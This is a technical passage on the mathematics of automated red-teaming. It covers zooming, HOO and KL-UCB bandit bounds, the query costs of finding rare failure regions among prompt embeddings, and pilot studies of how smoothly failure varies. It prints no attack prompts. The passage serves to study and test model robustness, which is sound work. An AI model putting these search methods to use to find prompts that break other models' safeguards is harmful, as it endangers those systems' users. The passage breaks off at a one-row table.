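p(x*) ≤ p(y) + r(y) ≤ index(y) ≤ index(x) ≤ p(x) + 3r(x)

The first step follows from the Lipschitz condition, because x* is within r(y) of y. The second holds because the average at y is at most r(y) too low, and the index adds 2r(y) to it. The third holds because the algorithm chose x over y, or because x and y are the same prompt. The last holds because the average at x is at most r(x) too high. So the gap of x, Δ(x) = p(x*) − p(x), is at most 3r(x) whenever the algorithm plays x.

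This inequality limits how often the algorithm tries a bad prompt. Substituting the formula for the radius gives

n(x) ≤ 18 ln T / Δ(x)²

For T = 10,000, a prompt that fails 50 percentage points less often than the best gets at most 663 tries. For a prompt 10 points below the best, the limit is about 16,600, which exceeds the budget. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to abandon poor prompts quickly, but it may use many tries on prompts that are nearly the best.

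The inequality also implies that bad active prompts are spread out. The algorithm activates a prompt only if it lies outside the balls of those already active, and a prompt with a large gap still has a large ball. The distance between two active prompts is therefore more than about a third of the smaller gap. If active prompts are all 0.3 below the best, they are at least 0.1 apart, so only about ten fit on the line from 0 to 1.

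Slivkins's proof uses the factor of 3 even just after a try, when the radius is slightly smaller than it was when the algorithm chose the prompt. The 2008 paper uses a factor of 4 to allow for this shrinkage. The difference affects only the constants in the final bound.

To get the total regret, group the active prompts by gap. Those with a gap between r and 2r are more than r/3 apart, so there can be no more of them than the number of sets of diameter r/3 needed to cover all prompts with such gaps. Call this number N(r). Each of these prompts costs at most its gap times its number of tries, or 18 ln T / r. Prompts with gaps below some cutoff δ cost at most δ per query between them. Adding up over r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to the cutoff, gives

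R(T) ≤ δT + Σ (18 ln T / r) × N(r)

The cutoff δ appears only in the proof, so the bound holds for whichever δ makes it smallest. The fixed grid has to cover the whole space at one resolution, while the zooming algorithm needs fine resolution only where prompts are nearly as good as the best.

### Covering dimension and zooming dimension

The covering number of a space at radius ε is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover it. The covering dimension is the smallest d for which the covering number is at most c × ε^(−d) for every ε, where c is a fixed multiplier. Slivkins and Kleinberg et al. count sets of diameter ε instead of balls, which changes only the constant c. A line of length 1 needs about 1/ε pieces of length ε, so its covering dimension is 1. A square needs about 1/ε² pieces, so its covering dimension is 2.

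The multiplier c matters for prompts because a pool is finite. Any pool of 10,000 prompts can be covered by 10,000 sets at every scale, so its dimension is 0 when c = 10,000. The dimension is therefore informative only when c is reasonably small.

The zooming dimension uses the same formula but counts only the prompts whose gap is between r and 2r. It is the smallest d for which N(r) ≤ c × r^(−d) at every scale r. Slivkins's formal definition is written with the whole space instead of this set, but the surrounding text and the proof use the set.

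In the worked example, the prompts with gaps between r and 2r form two intervals of length r, one on each side of the peak. For r = 0.1, these intervals run from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. Three pieces of length r/3 cover each interval, so N(r) is at most 6 at every scale. The zooming dimension is therefore 0 with c = 6, although the covering dimension of the line is 1.

The result depends on the shape of the peak. Suppose the top is rounded, with p(x) = 0.8 − (x − 0.7)²/2. A gap of r now occurs √(2r) away from the peak, so for r = 0.01 the two intervals are each about 0.059 long, and covering them takes 36 pieces of length r/3 instead of 6. The number of pieces grows in proportion to r^(−1/2) as r shrinks, so the zooming dimension is 1/2. A rounded peak has many prompts that are almost as good as the best one and hard to tell apart from it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the general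 rule that a smooth, rounded peak in d dimensions has zooming dimension d/2.

If the zooming dimension is d with multiplier c, choosing the best cutoff gives

R(T) of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (c ln T)^(1/(d+2))

This bound has the same form as the grid's, with the zooming dimension replacing the covering dimension. The exponent is 1/2 for the sharp peak and 3/5 for the rounded one, compared with 2/3 for the grid. The algorithm does not need d or c as inputs.

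The zooming dimension can also be low because the best prompts are in a simple part of a complicated space. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* gives the example of a tree with two main branches. In one, every node splits in two, and in the other, every node splits in ten. If distances halve at each level, the branches have covering dimensions of 1 and about 3.3. When the only best arm is in the first branch, the zooming dimension is at most 1, because the expected rewards in the other branch are all at least some fixed amount below the best and the algorithm never needs to search that branch finely. A prompt pool could have a similar structure if some topics were much more varied than others.

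A search can need many queries even with a low zooming dimension, because the multiplier c can be very large when the highest failure rate is low and most prompts never fail.

### The lower bound, and what "optimal" means

No algorithm can improve on the grid's regret exponent for every arrangement of failures. Slivkins proves this with payoffs that are 1/2 everywhere except on a narrow bump, where they rise to 1/2 + ε. The Lipschitz condition requires the bump to extend at least ε on each side of its centre, so about 1/(2ε) separate bumps would fit on the line, and the algorithm has to find which one is real. Distinguishing 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples at each location, or about 1/ε³ in total. If ε is about T^(−1/3), the budget is barely enough to find the bump, and the algorithm loses ε on a constant fraction of its queries. Its regret is therefore of order T × T^(−1/3)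 = T^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and constants ignored, the bump is 0.046 high and could be in any of 11 places.

In d dimensions, the same argument gives T^((d+1)/(d+2)). For each algorithm, there is some Lipschitz function on which its regret is at least this large. The fixed grid matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so it is minimax optimal (optimal in the worst case). The zooming algorithm is too, so worst-case optimality doesn't show that zooming has an advantage. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) makes the same point. If near-optimal arms are spread over the whole space, the zooming dimension equals the covering dimension and adapting the grid does not improve the bound.

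Zooming does better when the zooming dimension is small, and a matching lower bound applies here too. For any zooming dimension up to the covering dimension, no algorithm can guarantee a better exponent on all problems with that zooming dimension. Slivkins notes that this holds for Euclidean spaces, among others.

If the constant in the regret bound may depend on the payoffs, regret on a finite set of arms can grow as slowly as ln T. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no infinite space allows this rate. Every prompt pool is finite, but a tester whose budget is too small to try each prompt once will never reach the point where the logarithmic rate matters.

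None of these results shows that an algorithm is optimal for the particular function a tester faces. Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, point out that the zooming dimension describes only how the set of near-best arms grows as the gap approaches zero. Their own bound adds up the contribution of every part of the space:

R(T) of order ln T × ∫ dx / max(Δ(x), cutoff)^(d+1)

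Here d is the dimension of the whole space, and the cutoff is the smallest gap the budget can resolve. In one dimension, a region 0.1 below the best contributes 25 times as much per unit of length as a region 0.5 below it. For algorithms that achieve the standard worst-case rate, Potfer and Perchet also prove a lower bound that nearly matches the part of the integral covering larger gaps.

Potfer and Perchet's result improves on the standard bound when the best arms form a plateau instead of a single point. Suppose p(x) is 0.8 everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls steadily on both sides. The zooming dimension is 0, so the standard bound is of order √T. Theirs is of order T^(1/3), because queries anywhere on the plateau add no regret. A family of rewordings that all make a model fail equally often forms such a plateau.

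The lower bound also depends on noise, which is greatest when the expected payoff is near 1/2. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a modified confidence radius does better when the best arm's expected payoff is close to 1. If it is exactly 1, the change is equivalent to lowering the zooming dimension d by one. If the target model and judge always give the same output for the same prompt, there is no randomness, and the regret exponent falls from (d+1)/(d+2) to (d−1)/d. For a zooming dimension of 2, that means √T instead of T^(3/4).

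### Weaker conditions, and a tree instead of balls

The proof never compares two mediocre prompts. It uses the Lipschitz condition only once, between the best prompt and the active prompt that covers it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore need only

p(x*) − p(x) ≤ dist(x, x*) for every prompt x

The failure probability must not fall too steeply from its highest point, but it can change abruptly elsewhere. The distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality either, which is useful because cosine distance, a common way to compare embeddings, does not satisfy it.

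At about the same time, Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010) developed a different algorithm, hierarchical optimistic optimisation (HOO), in *X-Armed Bandits*. It replaces confidence balls with a binary tree of regions that the tester chooses in advance. The root is the whole space, and each region splits into two smaller ones. On the line, the regions would be the whole line, then its halves, quarters and so on.

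HOO records the number of queries made in each region and their average reward. After n queries in total, a region at depth h that has received m of them gets the score

U = average + √(2 ln n / m) + ν₁ρ^h

The last term limits how much the failure probability can vary within the region. On the rescaled line it is the region's length, so ν₁ = 1 and ρ = 1/2. Suppose 60 of the first 200 queries fell in the region from 0.5 to 0.75, and 33 of those 60 produced failures. The region's score is 0.55 + 0.42 + 0.25 = 1.22. Its two halves also have scores, and the larger of these is another valid upper bound for the whole region. HOO uses the lower of the two bounds, which is called the B-value. Regions with no queries have an infinite B-value.

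To choose a prompt, HOO starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the half with the higher B-value until it reaches a region it has not yet sampled. It sends one prompt from that region, adds the region to the tree, and updates the counts along the path. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), a paper on planning with continuous actions, describes HOO as quickly focusing on the area where the best actions may lie. Bubeck and colleagues show that, on a test function with several peaks, the tree after 10,000 rounds is deep near the highest values and shallow elsewhere.

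In red-teaming, HOO differs from zooming mainly because it pools results. It averages the responses to all the prompts tried in a region, and it can send a new prompt with every query instead of repeating a few, which would help a search for many distinct failures. But each average mixes prompts with different failure probabilities, so it is less informative about any one prompt.

The assumption behind HOO is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. Bubeck and colleagues call it weak Lipschitzness:

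p(x) − p(y) ≤ max{p(x*) − p(x), dist(x, y)}

For the best prompt, the first term in the brackets is zero, so the failure probability can fall no faster than the distance allows. Larger drops are possible near a worse prompt. For example, if the best prompt triggers a failure 80% of the time and x does so 50% of the time, a prompt right next to x may do so only 20% of the time, which the full Lipschitz condition forbids.

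A variant called local-HOO needs a condition of this kind only near the best prompts, and the failure probability can vary in any way elsewhere. The relaxed condition for zooming applies across the whole space but compares each prompt only with the best one. Local-HOO's condition also restricts how other good prompts near the best ones relate to their neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that neither condition is weaker in general.

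Under weak Lipschitzness, HOO has essentially the same regret guarantee as zooming. Its bound uses the near-optimality dimension, which equals the zooming dimension when the distance is a true metric. Instead of a covering oracle, HOO requires a tree whose regions shrink at a steady, known rate. In Euclidean space, splitting each box in half along its longest side produces such a tree, but with 500-dimensional embeddings, halving every side takes 500 levels of splits. If only pairwise distances between prompts are available, a suitable tree may be hard to build.

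HOO can also do better when the tester knows the shape of the peak. For the rounded peak, measuring dissimilarity by squared distance instead of distance reduces the near-optimality dimension from 1/2 to 0. More generally, if there are finitely many peaks and the tester knows how sharply they fall away, local-HOO has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in any number of dimensions. The number of dimensions then affects the constant instead of the exponent. In one example with a rounded peak in D dimensions, the bound includes a factor of 128^(D/4), which more than triples with each added dimension. Bubeck and colleagues attribute this growth to the initial global search for the peak, which no choice of dissimilarity can avoid.

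## Working out how many queries the first rare failure costs

A search for a rare failure begins with a run of safe responses, and the zooming algorithm has no promising region to zoom in on until that run ends. Regret bounds cover the whole search at once, so they don't show how long the run lasts. A separate calculation does, and the number of queries it gives is discouragingly large once the embedding has more than a few dimensions.

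### Hiding one failure region

Suppose the worst prompt, x*, fails with probability h. The failure probability can drop by at most L per unit of distance, so every prompt closer than h/L to x* also has some chance of failing. The failure region therefore has a radius of at least h/L. In the hard case it has no more than that, and every other prompt is perfectly safe:

p(x) = max(0, h − L × dist(x, x*))

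We divide the space into N separate places, each just big enough for such a region, and put the region in one of them at random, with its peak at the centre.

An adaptive search chooses each prompt using the results so far. Until something fails, those results are all zeros, so they can't steer the search. Its prompts up to the first failure form a list that the tester could have written in advance. (A search that makes random choices simply picks one such list at random.) Each prompt on the list lies in at most one place. That place contains the region with probability 1/N, and if it does, the response is a failure with probability at most h. Adding up over B queries gives

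Pr(at least one failure in B queries) ≤ Bh/N

An even chance of finding anything therefore takes at least N/(2h) queries.

If the embeddings fill a unit cube in d dimensions and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, a ball is a small cube with sides of 2h/L. With L = 1 and h = 0.1, the sides are 0.2, so five small cubes fit along each edge of the unit cube and N = 5^d. The table gives the number of queries needed for an even chance of finding one failure.

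| Dimensions | Places N | Lower limit for any search | Best fixed list | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 125 | 165 | 520 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 | 20,600 | 130,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 49 million | 64 million | 745 million |

The best fixed list requires the tester to know where the N centres are. The tester sends each centre once, then repeats the list, and after k passes has found a failure with probability 1 − 0.9^k. This probability reaches one half during the seventh pass, so the lower limit is close to what a search can achieve.

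The limit equals (1/2h) × (L/2h)^d, so doubling L in five dimensions multiplies it by 32. Failures that are easy to confirm can be just as hard to find. If h is 0.5 and L is 5, there are again 5^d places, and the search still requires 9.8 million queries in ten dimensions.

Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, gives the noise-free version of this argument, where one query reveals the exact value at a point. If an algorithm has seen only zeros and has not queried one of the balls, the peak could be in that ball. The number of evaluations needed to get within ε of the best value is therefore the covering number at radius ε/L, to within one, and grid search achieves it. A stronger assumption, that the slope changes only gradually, halves the exponent from d to d/2, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with d. *Multi-Armed Bandits in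 Metric Spaces* has a noisy version, a "needle in haystack" lemma in which one good ball is drawn at random from many.

Red-teaming needs fewer samples per place than Slivkins's lower-bound example, where detecting a bump of height h takes about 1/h². Here the background failure rate is zero, so one failure is enough to detect a bump, and that takes about 1/h samples. For a height of 0.1, that means 10 samples instead of 100. This relies on an accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would raise one or two false alarms in 15,625 queries, and the tester would have to retest each one.

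A real pool is finite, which limits the number of queries but also weakens the smoothness assumption. If 10,000 prompts are scattered evenly through the ten-dimensional cube, a typical prompt's nearest neighbour is about 0.2 away, twice the radius of the failure region. Most prompts have no neighbour close enough to share their failures, so a search that relies on distance can't use the result for one prompt to find failures in others near it.

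### Random search does almost as well

In the table, random search takes roughly d + 1 times as many queries as the best list. A random prompt that lands in the failure region usually misses the centre, so its average failure probability is only h/(d + 1).

Most of this gap disappears if the tester doesn't know where the centres are. Suppose the peak is equally likely to be anywhere, and treat opposite faces of the cube as joined so that no position is special. Before the search starts, every query then has the same chance of success, h/(N(d + 1)), wherever the tester sends it. Adding these chances as before shows that the tester needs at least N(d + 1)/(2h) queries for an even chance of finding a failure. Random search needs 0.69 × N(d + 1)/h, so no search can be more than about 1.4 times as fast.

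The same holds without any geometry in the earlier pool, where 20 of 10,000 prompts fail half the time. Suppose the tester knows that the pool consists of 500 clusters of 20 prompts and that all the failures are in one cluster. Sending one prompt from each cluster takes 500 queries and finds a failure with probability one half. A tester who knows nothing about the clusters and picks prompts at random needs 693 queries for the same probability. Knowing exactly how the failures cluster therefore saves 28% of the queries.

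*From Random Search to Bandit Learning in Metric Measure Spaces* (Han, Feng and Wang, 2024) analyses random search more generally, using the scattering dimension to measure how easily it finds good arms. Suppose a point is drawn at random from any ball containing the best arm, and let α be a fraction between 0 and 1. The scattering dimension is the smallest exponent s for which, with probability at least κα^s for some constant κ, the point's payoff falls short of the best arm's by at most α times the ball's payoff range. Without noise, the payoff gap between the best arm and the best of T random draws is of order (1/(κT))^(1/s).

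For the hidden region, a random point in the whole cube lands in the top fraction α of the peak with probability α^d/N. The scattering dimension is therefore d and κ is at most 1/N, so the number of places, N, reappears in the constant. Han and colleagues also prove a result for noisy payoffs, with s + 1 in place of s, but it assumes continuous noise added to the payoff and doesn't cover responses scored 0 or 1.

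Their analysis also shows when random search does well. For a family of peaks with increasingly flat tops, the scattering and zooming dimensions add up to d. In ten dimensions, one very flat peak has a zooming dimension of 9, which is close to the worst case for a bandit, and a scattering dimension of 1, which is very good for random search. A flat peak has many near-best arms, which are hard to tell apart but easy to hit, so red-teaming failures with this shape aren't rare in the search space.

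LIPO, a search designed for Lipschitz functions, is no faster than random search at finding a hidden peak. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) propose it in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* for noise-free functions with a known L. It draws random candidates and skips any whose value can't match the best found so far, given the values at earlier points and the Lipschitz condition. They prove that LIPO is never worse than random search, and that both achieve the best possible worst-case rate, an error of order n^(−1/d) after n evaluations. On a hidden peak, the best value so far is 0 until the first hit. Every candidate could match that, so LIPO skips nothing and is identical to random search until it finds the region.

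Malherbe and Vayatis object that the functions behind the worst-case rate are of little practical interest because they are nearly constant except for a spike. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) repeats the objection, and Kleinberg and colleagues call their own hard examples contrived. The objection seems fair for tuning a machine-learning system, where most settings give different scores. It is much less convincing for rare failures, since "rare in space" means that the failure rate is nearly zero except in a few small regions. Even if prompts outside those regions fail once in a million responses, a thousand queries there will almost certainly find no failures.

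### A zooming dimension of zero

Finding the hidden region looks easy when judged by its zooming dimension. Covering the prompts near the top takes the same number of pieces at every scale, as with the sharp peak on the line, so the zooming dimension is 0. Regret therefore grows only as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, in any number of dimensions.

The cost is in the multiplier c. All the safe prompts have a gap of exactly h, so at that one scale the pieces have to cover nearly the whole cube. Kleinberg and colleagues work out the multiplier for a peak of height h above a flat background, with distances rescaled so that L = 1:

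c = max(64, 2/h)^d

When h is below 1/32, this multiplier equals 4^d × N, so it includes the full number of places. When h is 0.1, it is 64^d, or 4,096 in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. The regret bound is of order √(cT ln T), while a search that finds nothing has a regret of hT. Ignoring constants, the two-dimensional bound falls below hT only after about 6.4 million queries, although 125 to 165 are enough for an even chance of finding a failure. Much of that difference is slack in the proof, but even a tighter bound would have to include N.

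The algorithm itself also performs badly here. While every response is safe, all active prompts have an average of 0, so the algorithm always picks the one with the widest confidence ball, and the balls shrink together. With 10,000 queries in the two-dimensional example, it tries only about 15 to 25 different prompts, several hundred times each. Their balls are still wider than the failure region, so the region can lie between the tested prompts and never receive a query. Ten thousand random prompts would find it with probability above 99.99%.

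### Ruling out a prompt that has never failed

Part of this waste comes from the confidence radius. With T = 10,000, the zooming algorithm's standard radius falls below 0.1 only after about 1,842 tries of one prompt, even if every response has been safe. This seems like too many, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing 88 safe responses in a row.

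Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, build this reasoning into the UCB rule. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how hard it is to mistake one probability distribution for another. For an observed average a and a possible true probability q, it is

d(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

After n tries of a prompt, its upper bound at round t is the largest q for which n × d(a, q) ≤ ln t + c ln(ln t). Here c is a setting of the algorithm, unrelated to the multiplier above. Garivier and Cappé use c = 3 in their proofs and recommend c = 0 in practice. If nothing has failed, a = 0 and d(0, q) = −ln(1 − q). With c = 0, the bound is then the largest q at which n safe responses in a row have a probability of at least 1/t.

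| Rule, with no failures seen and t = T = 10,000 | Tries to bound p below 0.1 | Tries to bound p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard radius | 1,842 | about 184,200 |
| Quadratic divergence, c = 0 | 461 | 46,052 |
| KL divergence, c = 3 | 151 | 1,580 |
| KL divergence, c = 0 | 88 | 917 |

*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes ordinary UCB as the same rule with the quadratic 2(a − q)² in place of the KL divergence. The quadratic is never larger than the KL divergence, so its bound is valid but looser. The bound must hold even in the noisiest case, a prompt that fails about half the time, and responses vary much less when failures are rare. For small q, the KL divergence from 0 is about q and the quadratic is 2q², so the KL divergence is larger by a factor of about 5 at q = 0.1 and about 50 at q = 0.01.

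The other factor of 4 between the standard radius and KL with c = 0 comes from the error probability each allows. The standard radius allows about 1/T⁴ for each estimate, which the zooming proof uses to cover every prompt and every round at once, while the KL rule with c = 0 allows about 1/T. If KL also allowed only about 1/T⁴, it would need about 350 tries to bound p below 0.1.

The modified radius from Kleinberg and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the average is close to 0 or 1, but the constants in their proof are large. With a guaranteed error probability of 1/T, it takes about 7,100 safe responses to reach a radius of 0.1, which is more than the standard rule needs.

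With a KL-based radius, the zooming algorithm would spread the same 10,000 queries over roughly 70 to 115 prompts in the two-dimensional example, and some tested prompt would be within 0.1 of the peak wherever it was. This would be an improvement, though the regret proof would need reworking. But a better radius reduces only the number of queries per centre, not the number of centres. Testing each of the 25 centres 88 times takes 2,200 queries in two dimensions, and doing the same in ten dimensions takes about 860 million.

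### Graded scores, priors and extra regions

The lower limit on queries depends on three assumptions: all safe responses look the same, the failure region is equally likely to be anywhere, and there is only one such region. A tester may be able to change or dispute each of these.

Graded scores can remove the first condition. Benning points out that grid search is optimal in the worst case only because a flat function gives a better algorithm no information to use. In an extreme example with ten dimensions, the score is noise-free and equals 1 minus the average distance from the peak along each coordinate. A tester who knows that the score has this form can locate the peak exactly with eleven queries instead of 49 million, by querying one corner of the cube and its ten neighbouring corners.

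General guarantees are far weaker. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that LIPO's error shrinks exponentially if the function falls steadily away from its peak across the whole space. Even for a perfect cone, shrinking their bound by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes about 2,500 evaluations in two dimensions and about 3 × 10¹⁷ in ten. LIPO may do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a usable search in ten dimensions. A real judge's scores are also noisy and, as noted earlier, may favour prompts that never fail outright.

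Some adaptive systems use results from other models to estimate which places are more likely to contain a failure. Suppose earlier tests justify putting 80% of the probability on 100 of the 9.8 million places in ten dimensions. Ten passes through those 100 centres take 1,000 queries and find a failure with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 52%. Without the prior, 1,000 queries have at most a one in 100,000 chance of finding one. Of the solutions considered here, this one probably depends least on the embedding, because it works even if failures are scattered. But it helps only if the new model fails in the same places as the old ones.

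Having k failure regions instead of one divides the lower limit by k. With 100 regions in five dimensions, the limit drops from 15,625 queries to 156. In ten dimensions, it drops to 1,000 queries only if there are about 49,000 regions, or 0.5% of all places. Random search speeds up by the same factor, so extra regions don't give a Lipschitz method any more advantage over it in finding the first failure. The zooming bound gets worse, because the 64 in the multiplier becomes 64k.

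### Failures that depend on one direction

The dimension in these formulas can be smaller than the length of the embedding. Benning notes that an m-dimensional surface inside a larger space has covering numbers that grow with exponent m. If a model's 500-number embeddings of realistic prompts all lie near a two-dimensional surface, the number of queries needed is closer to the two-dimensional row of the table. A tester can stay near that surface without knowing its shape by drawing from a pool of realistic prompts.

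Failures could also have a simple structure even when the prompts don't. In a single-index model, the expected reward depends only on the embedding's position along one unknown direction θ, so p(x) = f(θ · x) for some unknown function f. If θ is one of the cube's axes, the failure region is a slab that is 0.2 thick and spans the cube in every other direction. Five such slabs fill the cube in any dimension, so a random prompt lands in the right one a fifth of the time. Prompts there fail 5% of the time on average, so a 50% chance of finding a failure takes 69 random queries, whether d is 10 or 500. Han and colleagues quote a similar earlier explanation for the success of random search in tuning neural networks, which is that random points cover every low-dimensional subspace densely, so nobody has to know which dimensions matter.

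*Single Index Bandits* (2025) introduced a bandit version of this model. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, then showed that the best possible regret when f can rise and fall is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as for an ordinary Lipschitz bandit on a line. The previous best bound was T^(3/4).

Their algorithm has two phases. In the exploration phase, it chooses arms at random and estimates θ by averaging the rewards, each multiplied by a vector that depends on how the embeddings are distributed. If the embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, that vector is the arm's embedding. It then projects every arm onto the estimated direction, divides the line into about T^(1/3) bins, and runs UCB on the bins.

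With rewards of 0 and 1, only failing prompts contribute to the average, so until one fails, the estimate is zero and gives no direction. Suppose that embeddings are standard normal and that a prompt fails 10% of the time if its position along θ is above 3, and never otherwise. About one prompt in 740 is in that range, so random search finds a failure about once every 7,400 queries. Each failing prompt is about 3.3 units out along θ but has random values in every other direction. In d dimensions, averaging m of them leaves an error of about √((d − 1)/m). Reducing the error to 1 unit takes nine failures (about 67,000 queries) in 10 dimensions and about 500 failures (3.7 million queries) in 500 dimensions.

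The general theory also suggests that these budgets are too small. Exploration lasts about d²T^(2/3) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it fits within a budget of T queries only if T is greater than d⁶. This threshold is a million queries in ten dimensions and more than 10¹⁶ in 500. In their experiments, Dey and colleagues instead stopped exploring once the estimate settled. Exploration took 21% to 29% of the rounds on two real datasets, but those tasks did not involve rare rewards.

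The method also requires f to have a non-zero average slope. A peak in the middle of a symmetric distribution has an average slope of zero because its rising and falling sides cancel out. The theory assumes that the learner knows the distribution of the embeddings and chooses from a fresh random set of arms in each round.

*Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) studies a related problem, in which each arm's reward depends on a random context through a single index. For Lipschitz functions, with no assumption about how far apart the arms' rewards are, the optimal regret over n rounds is of order n^(2/3) or √(dn), whichever is larger, where d is the dimension. The optimality result covers a structured subclass of these problems. For n = 10,000, √(dn) becomes the larger term at about d = 22. At d = 500 it is about 2,200, while finding nothing gives a regret of only 1,000 when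 the best arm's average reward is 0.1.

### After the first failure

Smoothness starts to help once a prompt has failed. In the hidden-region example, the peak must be within 0.1 of the failing prompt, so the tester can ignore almost all of the cube.

Random search usually finds a prompt on the side of a peak rather than at its top. The prompt it finds has an average failure probability of 2h/(d + 2), which is about 0.029 in five dimensions. Sending that prompt again is over 5,000 times as likely to produce a failure as sending a random one. Repeating a prompt requires no assumption about its neighbours, but smoothness lets us identify new failing prompts nearby. If a prompt fails 5% of the time and L is 1, every prompt within 0.02 of it fails at least 3% of the time.

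Climbing to the peak from there can still be slow. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from 6% by two standard errors takes about 4,200 samples of each prompt, while distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 200. A Lipschitz search is therefore much better at climbing to peaks with high failure rates than to peaks with low ones.

Finding one failure region does little to rule out a worse one elsewhere. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024), in *LIPO+*, prove a limit on how much of the space LIPO can exclude after each evaluation, and checked the proof in the Lean proof language. For a simple test function, one evaluation can exclude at most 78% of the space in two dimensions, 16% in five and about 0.2% in ten. In 50 dimensions the limit is about 10^(−28), so LIPO accepts practically every random candidate even after finding a good value. A tester who has found one failure can use smoothness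 to explore around it, but needs nearly as many queries to find the next region as to find the first.

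## Measuring whether failure is smooth over an embedding

The calculations so far have taken the Lipschitz constant L as given. In practice, a tester has a pool of prompts and an embedding model, but doesn't know how quickly the failure probability changes between neighbouring prompts. The tester can run a pilot study, running each of a few hundred prompts several times and comparing the failure rates of prompts at different distances. This can show whether failures cluster, but not that L is small everywhere, which the zooming algorithm's guarantee requires.

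### Choosing an encoder and a distance

The encoder is the model that computes the embeddings. Changing it changes every distance, so the same failures can look smooth under one encoder and scattered under another.

The estimate of L also depends on which distance is used. For embeddings scaled to length 1, cosine distance is 1 minus the dot product, and straight-line distance is √(2 × cosine distance). Both put a prompt's neighbours in the same order, but they give different slopes. Two prompts at a cosine distance of 0.02 are 0.2 apart in a straight line, so a 10-percentage-point difference in their failure rates is a slope of 5 with cosine distance and 0.5 with straight-line distance. Straight-line distance is safer for estimating L because cosine distance shrinks with the square of straight-line distance, so slopes measured with it can grow without limit as prompts get closer.

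Much of the evidence about encoders comes from routing, the task of choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. A simple router looks up the most similar past prompts and averages each model's scores on them. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found that this method often matched or beat more complex learned routers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that trained routers ranked the models for each prompt hardly any better than nearest neighbours did. Ordinary performance therefore seems to be at least partly local in embedding space.

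*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging explanation for this success. In two collections of benchmark questions, RouterBench and SPROUT, over 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours under a standard encoder came from the same source dataset as the prompt. When the researchers removed that dataset from the training data, nearest-neighbour routing did no better than always using the same model. Its average score, accuracy minus a penalty for cost, was 0.6615 against 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT. Closeness in the embedding mostly reflected the type of task. Within a topic, neighbours were more alike in difficulty than random pairs, but only slightly on RouterBench.

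The nearest-neighbour rule did better when Torti and colleagues replaced the standard embeddings with the internal activations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it processed the prompt. The rule then scored 0.7007 and 0.7731 on unfamiliar datasets. The encoder also mattered in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, where the bandit learned faster from embeddings trained to group similar sentences than from those of a general language model.

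A pilot should compare at least two encoders, using half of the prompts to choose one and the other half to measure smoothness. It should also record each prompt's topic or template, and analyse pairs from different groups separately from pairs within the same group. If nearby prompts fail at similar rates only because they share a topic, the tester could use topics as arms and ignore distances.

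### Running the pilot

Random prompts from a large pool are rarely close together, so the sample has to include neighbours on purpose. A tester might draw 150 prompts at random and add the nearest neighbour of each. Neighbours of prompts already known to fail are worth testing too, but in a separate group, because including them would distort the averages. The tester then samples n responses to every prompt. The judge must stay the same throughout, and so must the model's settings, since Broadwater found that the average failure rate can rise with temperature.

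Let p̂(x) be the share of the n responses to x that fail. The simplest thing to plot is the chance that a response to one prompt fails, given that a response to another prompt at distance r has failed:

C(r) = Σ p̂(x) p̂(y) / Σ p̂(x)

Both sums run over all pairs of prompts about r apart, with each pair counted in both orders. If location makes no difference, C(r) is roughly the average failure rate at every distance. If failures cluster, C(r) is above that rate at short distances and falls as r grows.

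C(r) shows whether failures are near other failures, but not how much neighbours differ. For that, we can average the squared differences between failure rates. Sampling noise inflates these differences. Two prompts that both fail 30% of the time will typically appear to differ by about 14 percentage points if each has only 20 responses. The expected size of this error is known, so the tester can subtract it:

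V(r) = average of { [p̂(x) − p̂(y)]² − p̂(x)[1 − p̂(x)]/(n − 1) − p̂(y)[1 − p̂(y)]/(n − 1) }

A plot of V(r) against distance is a variogram, a standard tool in geology for measuring how quickly a quantity such as ore content changes across a site. If failure is smooth, V(r) approaches zero at short distances. If V(r) levels off above zero as distance shrinks, even close neighbours differ by more than sampling noise would produce, and geologists call this remaining difference the nugget.

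The correction works with as few as two responses per prompt. On a fixed budget, a tester who wants these two curves should usually sample many prompts a few times each.

Estimating slopes requires the opposite design. The slope between two prompts is |p̂(x) − p̂(y)| divided by their distance, and the tester should report the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum as well as the typical value. Noise distorts slopes most at short distances. If the two prompts that both fail 30% of the time are 0.02 apart, the apparent slope is about 7, although the true slope is zero. The steepest pairs in any pilot look steep partly because of sampling error, so the tester should sample them again and estimate their slopes from the new responses alone.

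### A small example

Suppose six prompts lie on a line and each gets 20 responses. The last column is the noise term each prompt contributes to V(r).

| Prompt | Position | Failures | Estimated failure probability | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0132 |
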